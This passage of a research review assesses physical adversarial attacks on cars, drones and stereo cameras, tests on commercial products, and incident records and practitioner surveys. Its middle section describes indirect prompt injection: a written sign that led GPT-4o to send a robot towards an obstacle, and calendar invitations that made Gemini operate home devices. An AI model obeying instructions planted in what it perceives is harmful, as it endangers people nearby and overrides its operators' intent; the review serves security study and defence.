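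To show what such a test adds, the researchers ran three stop-sign attacks in a simulator at speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour and under nine combinations of light and weather. Two of the attacks never caused a violation. The third caused violations only at 10 miles per hour, because a slow car records more frames while the pattern is working, so the tracker eventually drops the sign. Four of these researchers also worked on the 2023 study, so the two results are not fully independent. The simulator matched real driving fairly well for one attack, with an average correlation of 0.75 between its detection results and those from 20 real drives.

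*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* looked for studies that reported vehicle failures. Its search returned 9,748 papers, and its reviewers kept 21. These numbers make such work look rarer than it is, because the search terms were broad and a filter on journals and conferences removed most of the papers before anyone read them. Of the 21, eighteen concern cars and three concern drones. Most tested their attacks only in simulation. Most also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model, though usually little about the rest of the vehicle.

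That search ended in January 2024, and several publications from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some researchers have changed their habits since. *AD$^2$* tests end-to-end driving systems, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving commands, in closed-loop simulation with and without an attack. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that connects a driving simulator to real hardware and a real vehicle and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. The platform makes closed-loop tests easier, but its existence is not evidence that many teams run them.

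*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested attacks on two small research cars that follow a lane at 1 to 2 metres per second, and it cites the 2023 result as a central reason for testing on hardware. Only one attack left the cars' software and data alone. It projected false lane lines onto the road, which pulled the steering well away from normal without slowing the computer. The other attacks require the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle. One of them repeatedly recalculated its perturbation on the car's own computer, which delayed the processing of frames, so the perturbation may not be the only cause of the steering errors. Many full-sized cars have a second type of sensor that could contradict the camera, but neither research car did.

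### Pictures that a detector takes for signs

An attacker can make a car misbehave by hiding a stop sign or by making the car detect a sign that does not exist. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used a text-to-image model to produce images that look to people like logos or street art but that a detector identifies as a road sign. They had full knowledge of the detector they designed the images to fool.

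The researchers printed the images as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. Averaged over all conditions, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. For the false stop sign, the rate fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The rate for the false 5 km/h speed limit sign hardly fell, and was 96.6% at night. Two signs made by the same method can thus differ considerably in their sensitivity to light.

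Test conditions can change the result even more. The false stop sign fooled DETR, a detector that was not used to design it, in 99% of frames taken on a sunny day with the camera straight ahead. When the researchers digitally pasted the same kind of image into 1,000 varied street scenes, the rate was 42%.

In a closed-loop simulation, the false stop sign made the car stop needlessly in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks of this kind never did. Detection distance was again the main reason. The detector recognised the new image from about 30 metres, but it recognised one of the earlier images only from about 15, which left the car too little time to react. The result shows an effect on the whole system, but only in ten simulated runs with one type of detector.

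In a survey of 121 people, 21% mistook the images for a real sign, so most people would not brake for them. But only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so many would find it odd. Ma and colleagues also tested the posters on commercial cars, which the next section covers.

### Written signs that a robot obeys

Some newer robots and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a camera frame, the model might output "stop" or "continue", which other software turns into movement. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a sign with misleading text in the camera's view can change that output. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model through the data it processes rather than from its user.

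In this attack, the model reads the sign correctly but wrongly treats it as authoritative, whereas a classical perturbation exploits details that people ignore to make the model misidentify what is in front of it. In one test with a small robotic vehicle, the response from OpenAI's GPT-4o described the obstacle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still directed the vehicle to proceed on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe.

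Sign makers already design letters to stay legible from different distances and angles, so an attacker who uses a written sign has less trouble getting the message to the camera. A limit on the size of δ is a poor guide to the danger because the harm comes from what the words mean. Greater accuracy may not protect a model. GPT-4o was more susceptible than InternVL, an openly available model, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading of text. Bystanders can read the sign too, although signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked and might mean nothing to people nearby.

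The table shows the share of images for which each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, first without a sign and then with one. The first three rows cover images that were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a particular car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Car choosing a manoeuvre | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
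| Robotic vehicle, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's manoeuvre a third of the time without a sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. In the robotic vehicle tests, the researchers measured the rate without an attack by removing the objects that carried the signs, so the two conditions differ in more than the text. A blank sign would have been a better control. Other tests on images do support the text as the cause. In the landing task, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 6.3% of images when the wording was poorly chosen, 25.5% when it was well chosen but plainly printed, and 72.8% when the researchers had also optimised the sign's appearance.

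The rates for the robotic vehicle come from photographs it took, and the researchers inferred the collisions from the model's commands. The nearest thing to a closed-loop test was a simulated drone flight. The drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but it went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs with a sign. However, the researchers replayed the same flight path each time, so the drone's reactions could do little to change what its camera saw.

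Burbano and colleagues call their attacker black-box because the attacker does not know the model's parameters. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4o's parameters either. But their attacker can query the model in advance and knows its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. This access makes it considerably easier to find words that the model will follow. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, and these rates do not predict how a newer one would respond.

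Cars sometimes have to obey a sign held up by a road worker, so ignoring all written text would make them miss legitimate instructions. Burbano and colleagues therefore argue that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. GPT-4o followed the sign even though it had mentioned the possible collision.

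## Tests on commercial products

Wang and colleagues, who studied commercial sign recognition, found only two earlier studies that had tested printed patches or posters against commercial vehicles to hide a sign or fake one. Each study used one vehicle model and tried each attack only once.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four vehicles from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four they tested. Car 1 recognises only stop signs, Car 2 recognises both stop signs and speed limits, and Cars 3 and 4 recognise only speed limits, so the researchers had five functions to attack.

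Wang and colleagues tested whether patches could hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They chose three published methods, RP2 (by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE, because these were the only ones whose hiding patterns had transferred between models in physical tests. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt all three methods. On the original papers' own models, two of the rebuilt methods succeeded about as often as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often, at 84.5% compared with 60.5%. Poor copies therefore probably don't explain failures on the cars. The researchers used each method to design patterns on two open-source surrogate models, producing six patterns per sign and 30 combinations of sign, method, surrogate and vehicle.

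The researchers drove each car towards each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before reaching a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Every car displayed every unaltered sign. The cars could not have got the signs from a map, because the researchers had put them up only for the test.

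The car displayed the altered sign in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations, and in none of the three runs for the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between academic models.

Two of the six patterns made Car 2's stop-sign function fail every time, and these were the only successes. Car 2's speed-limit function withstood all six. The academic transfer rates did not predict these results. One of the two successful patterns came from RP2, which had the lowest reported rate of the three methods, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it never worked on these four cars.

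The 6.67% is an average over combinations, not the probability that a given car is vulnerable. An attacker needs only one pattern that works, and two worked against one of the five functions, the one in Car 2. Drivers of that car are therefore at risk even though the other cars had good results.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it includes every sale by all five candidate brands. They tested only four of those brands, and one model from each, and a brand may use different cameras in different models.

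### How a car remembers a sign

To find out why the attacks failed so often, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where it had been. Car 1 did not retain the sign after it was removed, but Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if it were still there. They displayed a speed limit as they passed the spot, or a stop sign until they had passed it.

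These cars store a sign's type and position until they have driven past it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. An ordinary tracker drops an object about three seconds after last detecting it. Because of this memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work whenever the car could recognise the sign, while a false sign has to be recognised only once.

Suppose an approach contains m such moments and an attack succeeds at each independently with probability p. A hiding attack succeeds with probability pᵐ, and a false sign with 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With a 50% chance at each of five moments, hiding succeeds in about 3% of approaches and a false sign in about 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both attacks.

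In Wang and colleagues' model, the number of moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. If d is 30 metres and t is 0.45 seconds, a car has about five moments at 30 mph and about 30 at 5 mph. The rooftop tests may therefore have been harder for the attacker than real roads, and the 6.67% may be too low for normal driving. The value of t is also uncertain, because the test with parked cars showed only that one second is enough. If a car needs the whole second, it has only about two moments at 30 mph, and the hiding attack's chance of success rises to roughly 25%.

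Real moments are not independent, because successive views show nearly the same sign in the same light. A pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the moments were perfectly linked, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time. In the five-moment example, the true chance of success therefore probably lies between 3% and 50% for hiding a sign and between 50% and 97% for producing a false one. If the chances at each moment are the same, hiding cannot be easier than producing a false sign, whether or not the moments are independent, because any attack that succeeds at every moment also succeeds at least once.

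Wang and colleagues then printed stop-sign patterns and measured how often the patterns fooled open-source detectors at each distance. They used the formula to estimate the effect on a car with this kind of memory.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

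Memory can also change which attack is more effective. SIB includes one attack that hides real signs and another that creates false ones. Measured frame by frame, its white-box hiding attack was about three times as effective as its false sign. With memory taken into account, the false sign's estimated success rate was 87.6%, nearly twice the 45.1% for hiding. The gap widened when the attacks were transferred to other models, with estimates of 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for hiding.

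These estimates come from open models and a formula that assumes independence. The researchers did not show false signs to the four cars, so they did not measure how often false signs work on commercial systems. Ma and colleagues did try false signs, in the form of posters, on commercial cars. A car with this kind of memory would have to mistake such a poster for a sign only once for the attack to work.

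Memory also cannot explain all the rooftop results. None of the six patterns fooled Car 1, even though it has no such memory. Two of them hid the sign from Car 2 throughout a slow approach, although that car does remember stop signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that some commercial systems may be more vulnerable than academic models because manufacturers tune them to avoid false alarms or are slow to adopt newer designs, but they could not examine the cars' internal systems to check. They reported the results to all the manufacturers concerned.

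### Drones that fly too close

A failed sign display gives a driver wrong information or none, but a drone that follows a person acts directly on its tracker's output. Xie and colleagues studied what happens when a printed pattern interferes with that output.

The tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer, as if the person had moved away. If a pattern makes the tracker draw a box half as tall as it should be when the drone is 12 metres away, the drone will approach to about 6 metres, as long as the pattern keeps having the same effect. At close range, someone can catch the drone with a net or knock it down. Xie and colleagues note that this person might be a criminal whom the police are following or the victim of a stalker.

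The researchers printed their patterns on umbrellas and first tested them on a drone they had built themselves, with full knowledge of the four trackers it ran. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the tracking box returned to its original size. Each of six umbrella designs was tested from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. The drone ended up within 9 metres of the umbrella in all 42 trials and within 6 metres in 41. Two designs brought it within half a metre every time, and the other four never did.

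The 9-metre result is weaker than it looks because the drone was already that close at the start of some trials. The half-metre result is much more convincing because every trial began at least 6 metres away. However, the drone was held by hand, so momentum and wind did not affect its movement, and the trials used the same person and place as the videos used to design the patterns.

The black-box tests on commercial drones were real, closed-loop flights, ten with each model.

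| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

These are system-level effects on products anyone can buy. The Mini 4 Pro had to cover 12 metres to reach the person, while the other two had to cover only about 2 metres, so the table does not show that it is the safest of the three. In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net and used the umbrella to knock down a HoverAir.

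Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. The others serve as a rough control, since their failure shows that a printed umbrella is not enough to confuse these trackers. The success rates therefore describe the best of several patterns, and an attacker who could not test them first might well choose a worse one.

The successful umbrella had averaged only 18.2% when the researchers tested how well it transferred between open-source trackers. That score averages over many thresholds, some of them very strict, so it is not directly comparable with the flight results. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from this low score that commercial drones were safe, or from FTE's 89.8% that commercial cars were vulnerable.

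Before publishing, Xie and colleagues told both manufacturers that the tracking functions of all three drones were vulnerable and that the attack sometimes led to high-speed collisions. They report no fix. Bystanders are unlikely to intervene, since only 5.9% of 200 people surveyed in the United States found the pattern suspicious. A later section covers how checks on a tracker's consistency performed against the attack.

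### Stereo cameras that misjudge distance

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) studies distance errors, rather than classification errors, in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images taken side by side. With such an error, a machine can identify an obstacle correctly and still put it in the wrong place.

Software for a stereo camera finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts from one to the other. The point's distance from the camera is inversely proportional to this shift. Suppose a point on an obstacle 10 metres away shifts by 8 pixels. If the software matches the wrong pair of points, it might measure 4 pixels and put the obstacle at 20 metres, or measure 12 pixels and put it at 6.7 metres. Repeating patterns make such errors more likely because one part looks like the next.

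The researchers found that simple repeating patterns let an attacker control the estimated distance fairly precisely, and they traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. The attack does not require adversarial machine learning. It affected two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, and a model that combines stereo images with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor.

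The tests also covered two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In simulation, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

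The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers ran the tests with a real vehicle at the university's controlled test site, projecting a pattern onto the back of another vehicle. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same error can occur without an attacker, for example when a camera faces a striped fence. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix it even if they consider deliberate attacks unlikely.

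*DepthVanish* (2025), a separate project, supports the general finding. Its printed patches made a board appear farther away to several deep-learning models, though the errors were smaller than in the digital tests. The project also tried its patches on a RealSense D435i.

Engineers build stereo cameras like these into their own machines. A test on a camera can show that its distance estimates are wrong, but whether a finished car or robot brakes as a result depends on its other sensors and its planning software. The braking test therefore matters more than the 20-metre figure, which is the largest error rather than a typical one. However, the braking test involved only one framework.

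### Tesla and Mobileye in 2019 and 2020

The best-known tests on commercial cars are now mainly of historical interest. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes three experiments on a Tesla Model S running software from early 2018. One image made the car turn on its wipers in dry conditions, and markings on the road interfered with its lane detection. In the third experiment, the lab steered the car with a gamepad, but only after breaking into its computer, so this was an ordinary intrusion and not an evasion attack.

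The team could hide a real lane line only with marks so conspicuous that they would probably have alerted the driver. But small marks were enough to make the car detect a lane that did not exist and steer towards oncoming traffic. The team suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken or partly covered lines, which would make it good at finding faint lanes. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a later paper on the same work by Jing, Tang and colleagues, attributed the false lanes to this high sensitivity. Making a detector less likely to miss worn lines may thus also make it more likely to accept false ones.

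Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies in full. Tesla dismissed the wiper test because the team had placed a television screen directly in front of the windscreen, and it noted that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta. It called the lane test "not a real-world concern", saying that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so, and it did not mention any change to lane detection. It said that updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main weakness behind the steering demonstration.

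Tesla's argument about the driver is somewhat persuasive for a system that requires constant attention, but it depends on the driver noticing in time. The researchers chose small marks because a driver might not notice them. The argument would also not apply to a driverless car.

In 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on two 2016 Teslas that used a camera from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. After the researchers made a small change to a 35 mph sign, the camera read it as 85 mph. The car's cruise control then accelerated toward that speed, and the tester braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

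The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team ran 125 tests of various changes over four days. The simplest change fooled the camera in 25 of 43 attempts, or 58%. After misreading a sign, the car did not speed up until the driver switched on the cruise control by double-tapping a lever.

McAfee's researchers first designed elaborate stickers to fool their own classifier, and these also fooled the Tesla's camera. The researchers then removed stickers one by one and found that the camera still misread the sign. The final change was simple enough to make without a surrogate model, so the test is weaker evidence for transfer than it first appears. It may only have shown that the camera was bad at reading an altered digit.

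CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding* reports a related objection from Mobileye, which did not consider the change an adversarial attack because the altered sign could also confuse a human eye. This is partly a dispute over the word "adversarial", since a perturbation can be adversarial whether or not it would also fool a person. Mobileye's more substantial argument was that the system was there to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would also use other sources, such as maps. A driver who misread the sign might still doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary road, but the older Tesla accepted it.

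McAfee had informed both companies in the autumn of 2019. Neither announced plans to change the cameras already on the road, but Mobileye said that newer versions could handle such signs. In what it called very limited testing, McAfee could not fool a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's team, told Fortune (2020) that attackers were unlikely to use the method before fully autonomous vehicles arrived.

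### Small samples, unnamed cars and new software

Tests on products are expensive and slow, so most results come from only a few runs. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per vehicle for three runs with each sign. They calculated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison. The last column of the table gives the range of true success rates consistent with some of the results in this section, using a standard 95% interval and treating the runs as independent.

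| Test | Successes | Consistent with a true rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one combination that failed | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| Wang and colleagues, one combination that succeeded | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| Xie and colleagues, Mini 4 Pro within 9 m | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Xie and colleagues, HoverAir X1 within 0.5 m | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| McAfee, simplest change to the sign | 25 of 43 | 42–73% |

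Three failures in a row are therefore weak evidence about any one pattern on any one car. But all 28 combinations failed, and 84 consecutive failures would be practically impossible if most of these attacks worked half the time. This is good evidence that existing hiding patterns usually fail on cars like these at low speed, though one of the 28 combinations could still work fairly often.

A few successes can be enough to prove that an attack is possible. Once a printed pattern has caused a commercial drone to collide with a person, further flights only measure how often this happens. A manufacturer can start looking for the cause without knowing the precise rate.

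Because Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to name the cars, the owner of a 2023 Nissan Sentra, for instance, cannot find out whether it is Car 2, and other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model. Anonymity protects owners from attackers who would otherwise know which car to target, but it also means the manufacturer faces no public pressure to fix the fault. Xie and colleagues named all three drones, so their results are easier to check.

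Product tests also go out of date. Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in new cars after 2016, and McAfee found in 2020 that the newest Teslas did not appear to read speed signs. Wang and colleagues later found evidence that Tesla again used cameras to read signs. A test on a 2016 Tesla therefore provides almost no information about a 2023 one. *Too Good to Be Safe*, which appeared two years after the original Keen report, still used the early 2018 software.

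A software update to a car or drone could stop an old pattern from working but leave the system open to a new one. In a plant, merely retraining the detector exposed many of Zizzo and colleagues' hidden attacks. To find out whether a manufacturer has fixed the weakness, researchers would have to design a new attack against the updated product.

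## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out every attack on a car or drone described so far. Evidence of attacks by anyone else comes from incident catalogues and surveys of people who build machine-learning models. Both contain very little about physical systems, which could mean that such attacks are rare or that nobody records them.

### The ATLAS case studies

Besides techniques, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue contains case studies, each labelled as an incident or an exercise (usually a test by researchers). As of 5 August 2026, the July 2026 release has 68 case studies: 50 exercises and 18 incidents. None concerns a vehicle, an industrial plant, a power grid or a medical device.

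Two exercises come closest. In one, researchers at the security company SafeBreach planted instructions in calendar invitations that made Google's Gemini assistant operate windows, boilers and lights in a connected home. The model followed text it should have ignored, and no sensor readings were altered. In the other, MITRE's testers used a printed pattern to make a commercial face identification service misidentify someone. If a connected home counts as a cyber-physical system, one of the 68 cases qualifies, and researchers carried it out.

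One of the cases MITRE labels an "incident" involved no hostile actor. Researchers found the source code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, behind a badly configured login. Most of the other 17 incidents involve malware, stolen credentials or tampered software. In five, somebody tried to deceive a model that checks people, web pages or software, or sold a tool for doing so.

| Target | What happened | Outcome |
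|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office's face recognition | Two people impersonated others using video made from photographs | $77 million in fraud |
| ID.me identity checks in California | A man submitted forged licences and matching selfies | At least $3.4 million in benefits |
| Commercial phishing detector | Unknown people altered logos on fake websites | One model fooled, but other components flagged the sites |
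| Identity checks at financial services | A criminal group sold software that makes fake documents and selfies | No particular victim described |
| Language models that analyse malware | An unknown author hid instructions in a malware prototype | Failed on the models that researchers tried |

Attackers fooled a classifier in fewer cases than even this short list suggests. In the ID.me case, the face matching gave the right answer, because the forged licence and the selfie showed the same man. To prepare for the two large frauds, the attackers mainly obtained stolen personal data, and in the Shanghai case some widely available tools, rather than information about the model.

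Real organisations sometimes study a model at great length. MITRE lists a report by Anthropic that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its Claude models. That is more than five times as many queries as Carlini and colleagues needed to recover a small network. But these companies sent their queries through a software interface and wanted a competing product, so the case is weak evidence of whether anyone would do the same to evade a car's camera.

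The catalogue's coverage is also uneven. MITRE has added 46 of the 68 cases since March 2025, and most of those concern chatbots, coding assistants and other software built on language models. The catalogue omits the tests on commercial cars and drones by Tencent, McAfee, Wang and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues. Since it leaves out well-known published tests on cars, it could easily leave out a real attack on a car too.

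Another public collection, the AI Incident Database, held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that a search of the database that month returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are now more than four years old, and the search could miss relevant incidents, since a news report about an altered road sign might use neither term.

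### Simple tactics in online security

Researchers design many adversarial perturbations by calculating or estimating a model's gradient, which measures how much each small change to an input would change the output. In a linear classifier, the weights give this measure. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use methods that take less effort. They draw on three cases from online security: Facebook's defences against spam, a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords), and a contest in evading such detectors.

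A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. The first three check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behaviour unlike ordinary users'. Only the last examines content, where the deep networks that researchers usually attack are most useful. Blocked spammers typically cannot tell which layer caught them, and the same post may receive different responses on different occasions. This makes it hard to learn about any one model from the system's behaviour. It is similarly hard for a driver to study a car's sign classifier from the dashboard.

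The phishing case is the closest thing in the paper to a search for real adversarial perturbations. In July 2022, the detector marked as uncertain 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most frequently targeted domains. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 (roughly 2%) that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. These mostly relied on crude changes, such as a blurred or cropped logo or a missing company name, and some combined several.

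The researchers acknowledge that they cannot be certain how attackers made these pages. An attacker may have blurred a logo by calculation or by guesswork. The sample is also biased towards the researchers' conclusion, because they examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-calculated perturbation would lead the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the sample would not include that page. The study is good evidence that many attackers use simple tactics, but much weaker evidence that few use sophisticated ones.

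The contest gave participants 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that each would evade seven detectors, which returned a probability for every page submitted. Four teams succeeded on all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack takes, and by that measure the first team's attack took the least. But that team had two people and made its last submission on the final day, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The elapsed time somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the winners waited to see how others were doing. Still, an attack that uses few queries can require a great deal of skilled work, and this also applies to copying neural networks.

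Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used image data, and only 20% included experiments on a real machine-learning system.

### Whether the argument carries over to cars and plants

None of the three cases involves a physical system, so applying the argument to one is an inference. It fits road signs fairly well. McAfee's simplest change to a speed sign, for example, required no surrogate. Someone who only wants a car to miss a stop sign can also cover or remove it, which requires no knowledge of the model and affects human drivers too.

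The argument is less convincing for an industrial plant. Replay is the simplest way to hide an attack there, but in the water-network experiments it often backfired when the intruder controlled only some of the sensors. In a power grid, false data that is only roughly consistent usually fails the residual check. To stay hidden, an intruder with partial control may therefore have to calculate the false readings. Hiding might be unnecessary, though, if the damage takes only a few minutes.

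Phishers also have different incentives from attackers of cyber-physical systems. They make money through repetition and lose little when a page fails. A failed attempt in a plant may expose an intrusion that was difficult to achieve, and a government that attacks another country's power grid is not trying to make a profit. Such attackers have more reason to prepare offline and more money to do it with, so phishers' behaviour is a poor guide to theirs.

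### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that never enter a public database, because respondents can remain anonymous. In a survey published in 2022, Kathrin Grosse and others asked 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry how concerned they were about attacks in general and about particular kinds. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that the earlier survey found few incidents, but that these included real cases of both poisoning and evasion.

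This is evidence that evasion happens outside research, but respondents may mistake ordinary errors for attacks, and a reported evasion need not involve a physical system. Apruzzese and colleagues summarize these respondents' general view of countermeasures as "Why do so?" They also cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies, in which most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning.

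In their 2024 study, Grosse and colleagues examined whether the conditions for an attack exist in practice. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people working with AI, 201 of whom answered all 43 questions. The main questions concerned what a third party, meaning anyone outside the company and its clients, could see or change.

White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs, and 4.1% of respondents reported that third parties had both. Another 34.6% reported conditions that would allow black-box evasion. Almost half (48.1%) said that third parties could not query the model. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not restrict access more than others did.

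The next table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
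| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the published attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few respondents set a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 500 queries would be possible against systems with no limit and some with a high limit, but not against most systems. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much access. They recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries and on transfer attacks, which need none.

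These figures are hard to apply to cars. Anyone can query a car's model by showing its camera a sign. An engineer at a car maker who is thinking about networks and passwords may not consider this, and might reasonably answer that outsiders cannot query the model because it has no software interface. Grosse and colleagues caution that they learned only about channels known to practitioners and that the real threat may be greater.

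The sample includes some people from relevant industries, with about 9% (roughly 25 people) working for car makers or their suppliers and 15.5% (roughly 42) in healthcare. The paper does not give separate results for these groups. A percentage based on 25 people would have a margin of error of about 20 points, compared with about 6 points for the full sample. Respondents came mainly from Europe and North America.

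About 27% of respondents used models with 10 to 100 features, a range that includes the 51 variables of the SWaT water plant. Academic work on evasion has concentrated on images, which have many more features. The few experiments on water plants therefore involve models with a number of features common in industry.

### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in an AI-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. Flock's roadside cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch that the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car, and that he had run around 31 million tests beforehand.

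This is a single test reported by Swearingen, who made the pattern and has a commercial interest in the result. Fast Company Middle East (2026) describes his project, noRecognition, as a crowdfunded clothing brand that promises its patterns will confuse 11 computer vision models. Other outlets covered the demonstration, including TechSpot in *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), but their articles rely on his account and add no further tests. The Carscoops article includes no response from Flock, and the video of the demonstration had not come out at the time.

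One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate from 2.5% to 100%, by the same 95% method used for the product tests above. The reported result also lacks a control like the one in the stop-sign trials, so the camera might have missed the car without the wrap too. Repeated passes with and without the wrap would settle this with fairly little effort.

If the result holds up, it will show that a printed pattern can affect a commercial classifier whose makers do not publish its parameters. It will not show the kind of system-level effect that matters for a car or a drone, because the camera informs people rather than steering a vehicle. Like the exercises in ATLAS, the demonstration was not an attack by a real adversary.

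The public reaction may matter more than the test. Schappert (2026) reports in *Fighting Flock* that opponents of the cameras are trying everything from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. These people have an everyday motive and can try again whenever they drive, which makes them more like phishers than like an intruder in a power grid. The barriers also fit the claim that people who want to defeat a model often start with something simple.

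### What missing records can show

An evasion enters a public record only if the victim notices a problem, recognises it as a deliberate attack on a model, and tells somebody who publishes it. Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice 20% of attacks, correctly identify a quarter of those, and disclose a fifth of the attacks they identify. Then 1% of attacks become public, and the chance that none would appear in the records is about 60% if 50 attacks took place and about 1 in 23,000 if 1,000 did.

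An empty record can therefore be evidence that such attacks are not very common, but it does not show whether there have been none or a few dozen. Even the first conclusion depends on the reporting rate. If only 1 attack in 10,000 became public, probably none of 1,000 attacks would appear in the records.

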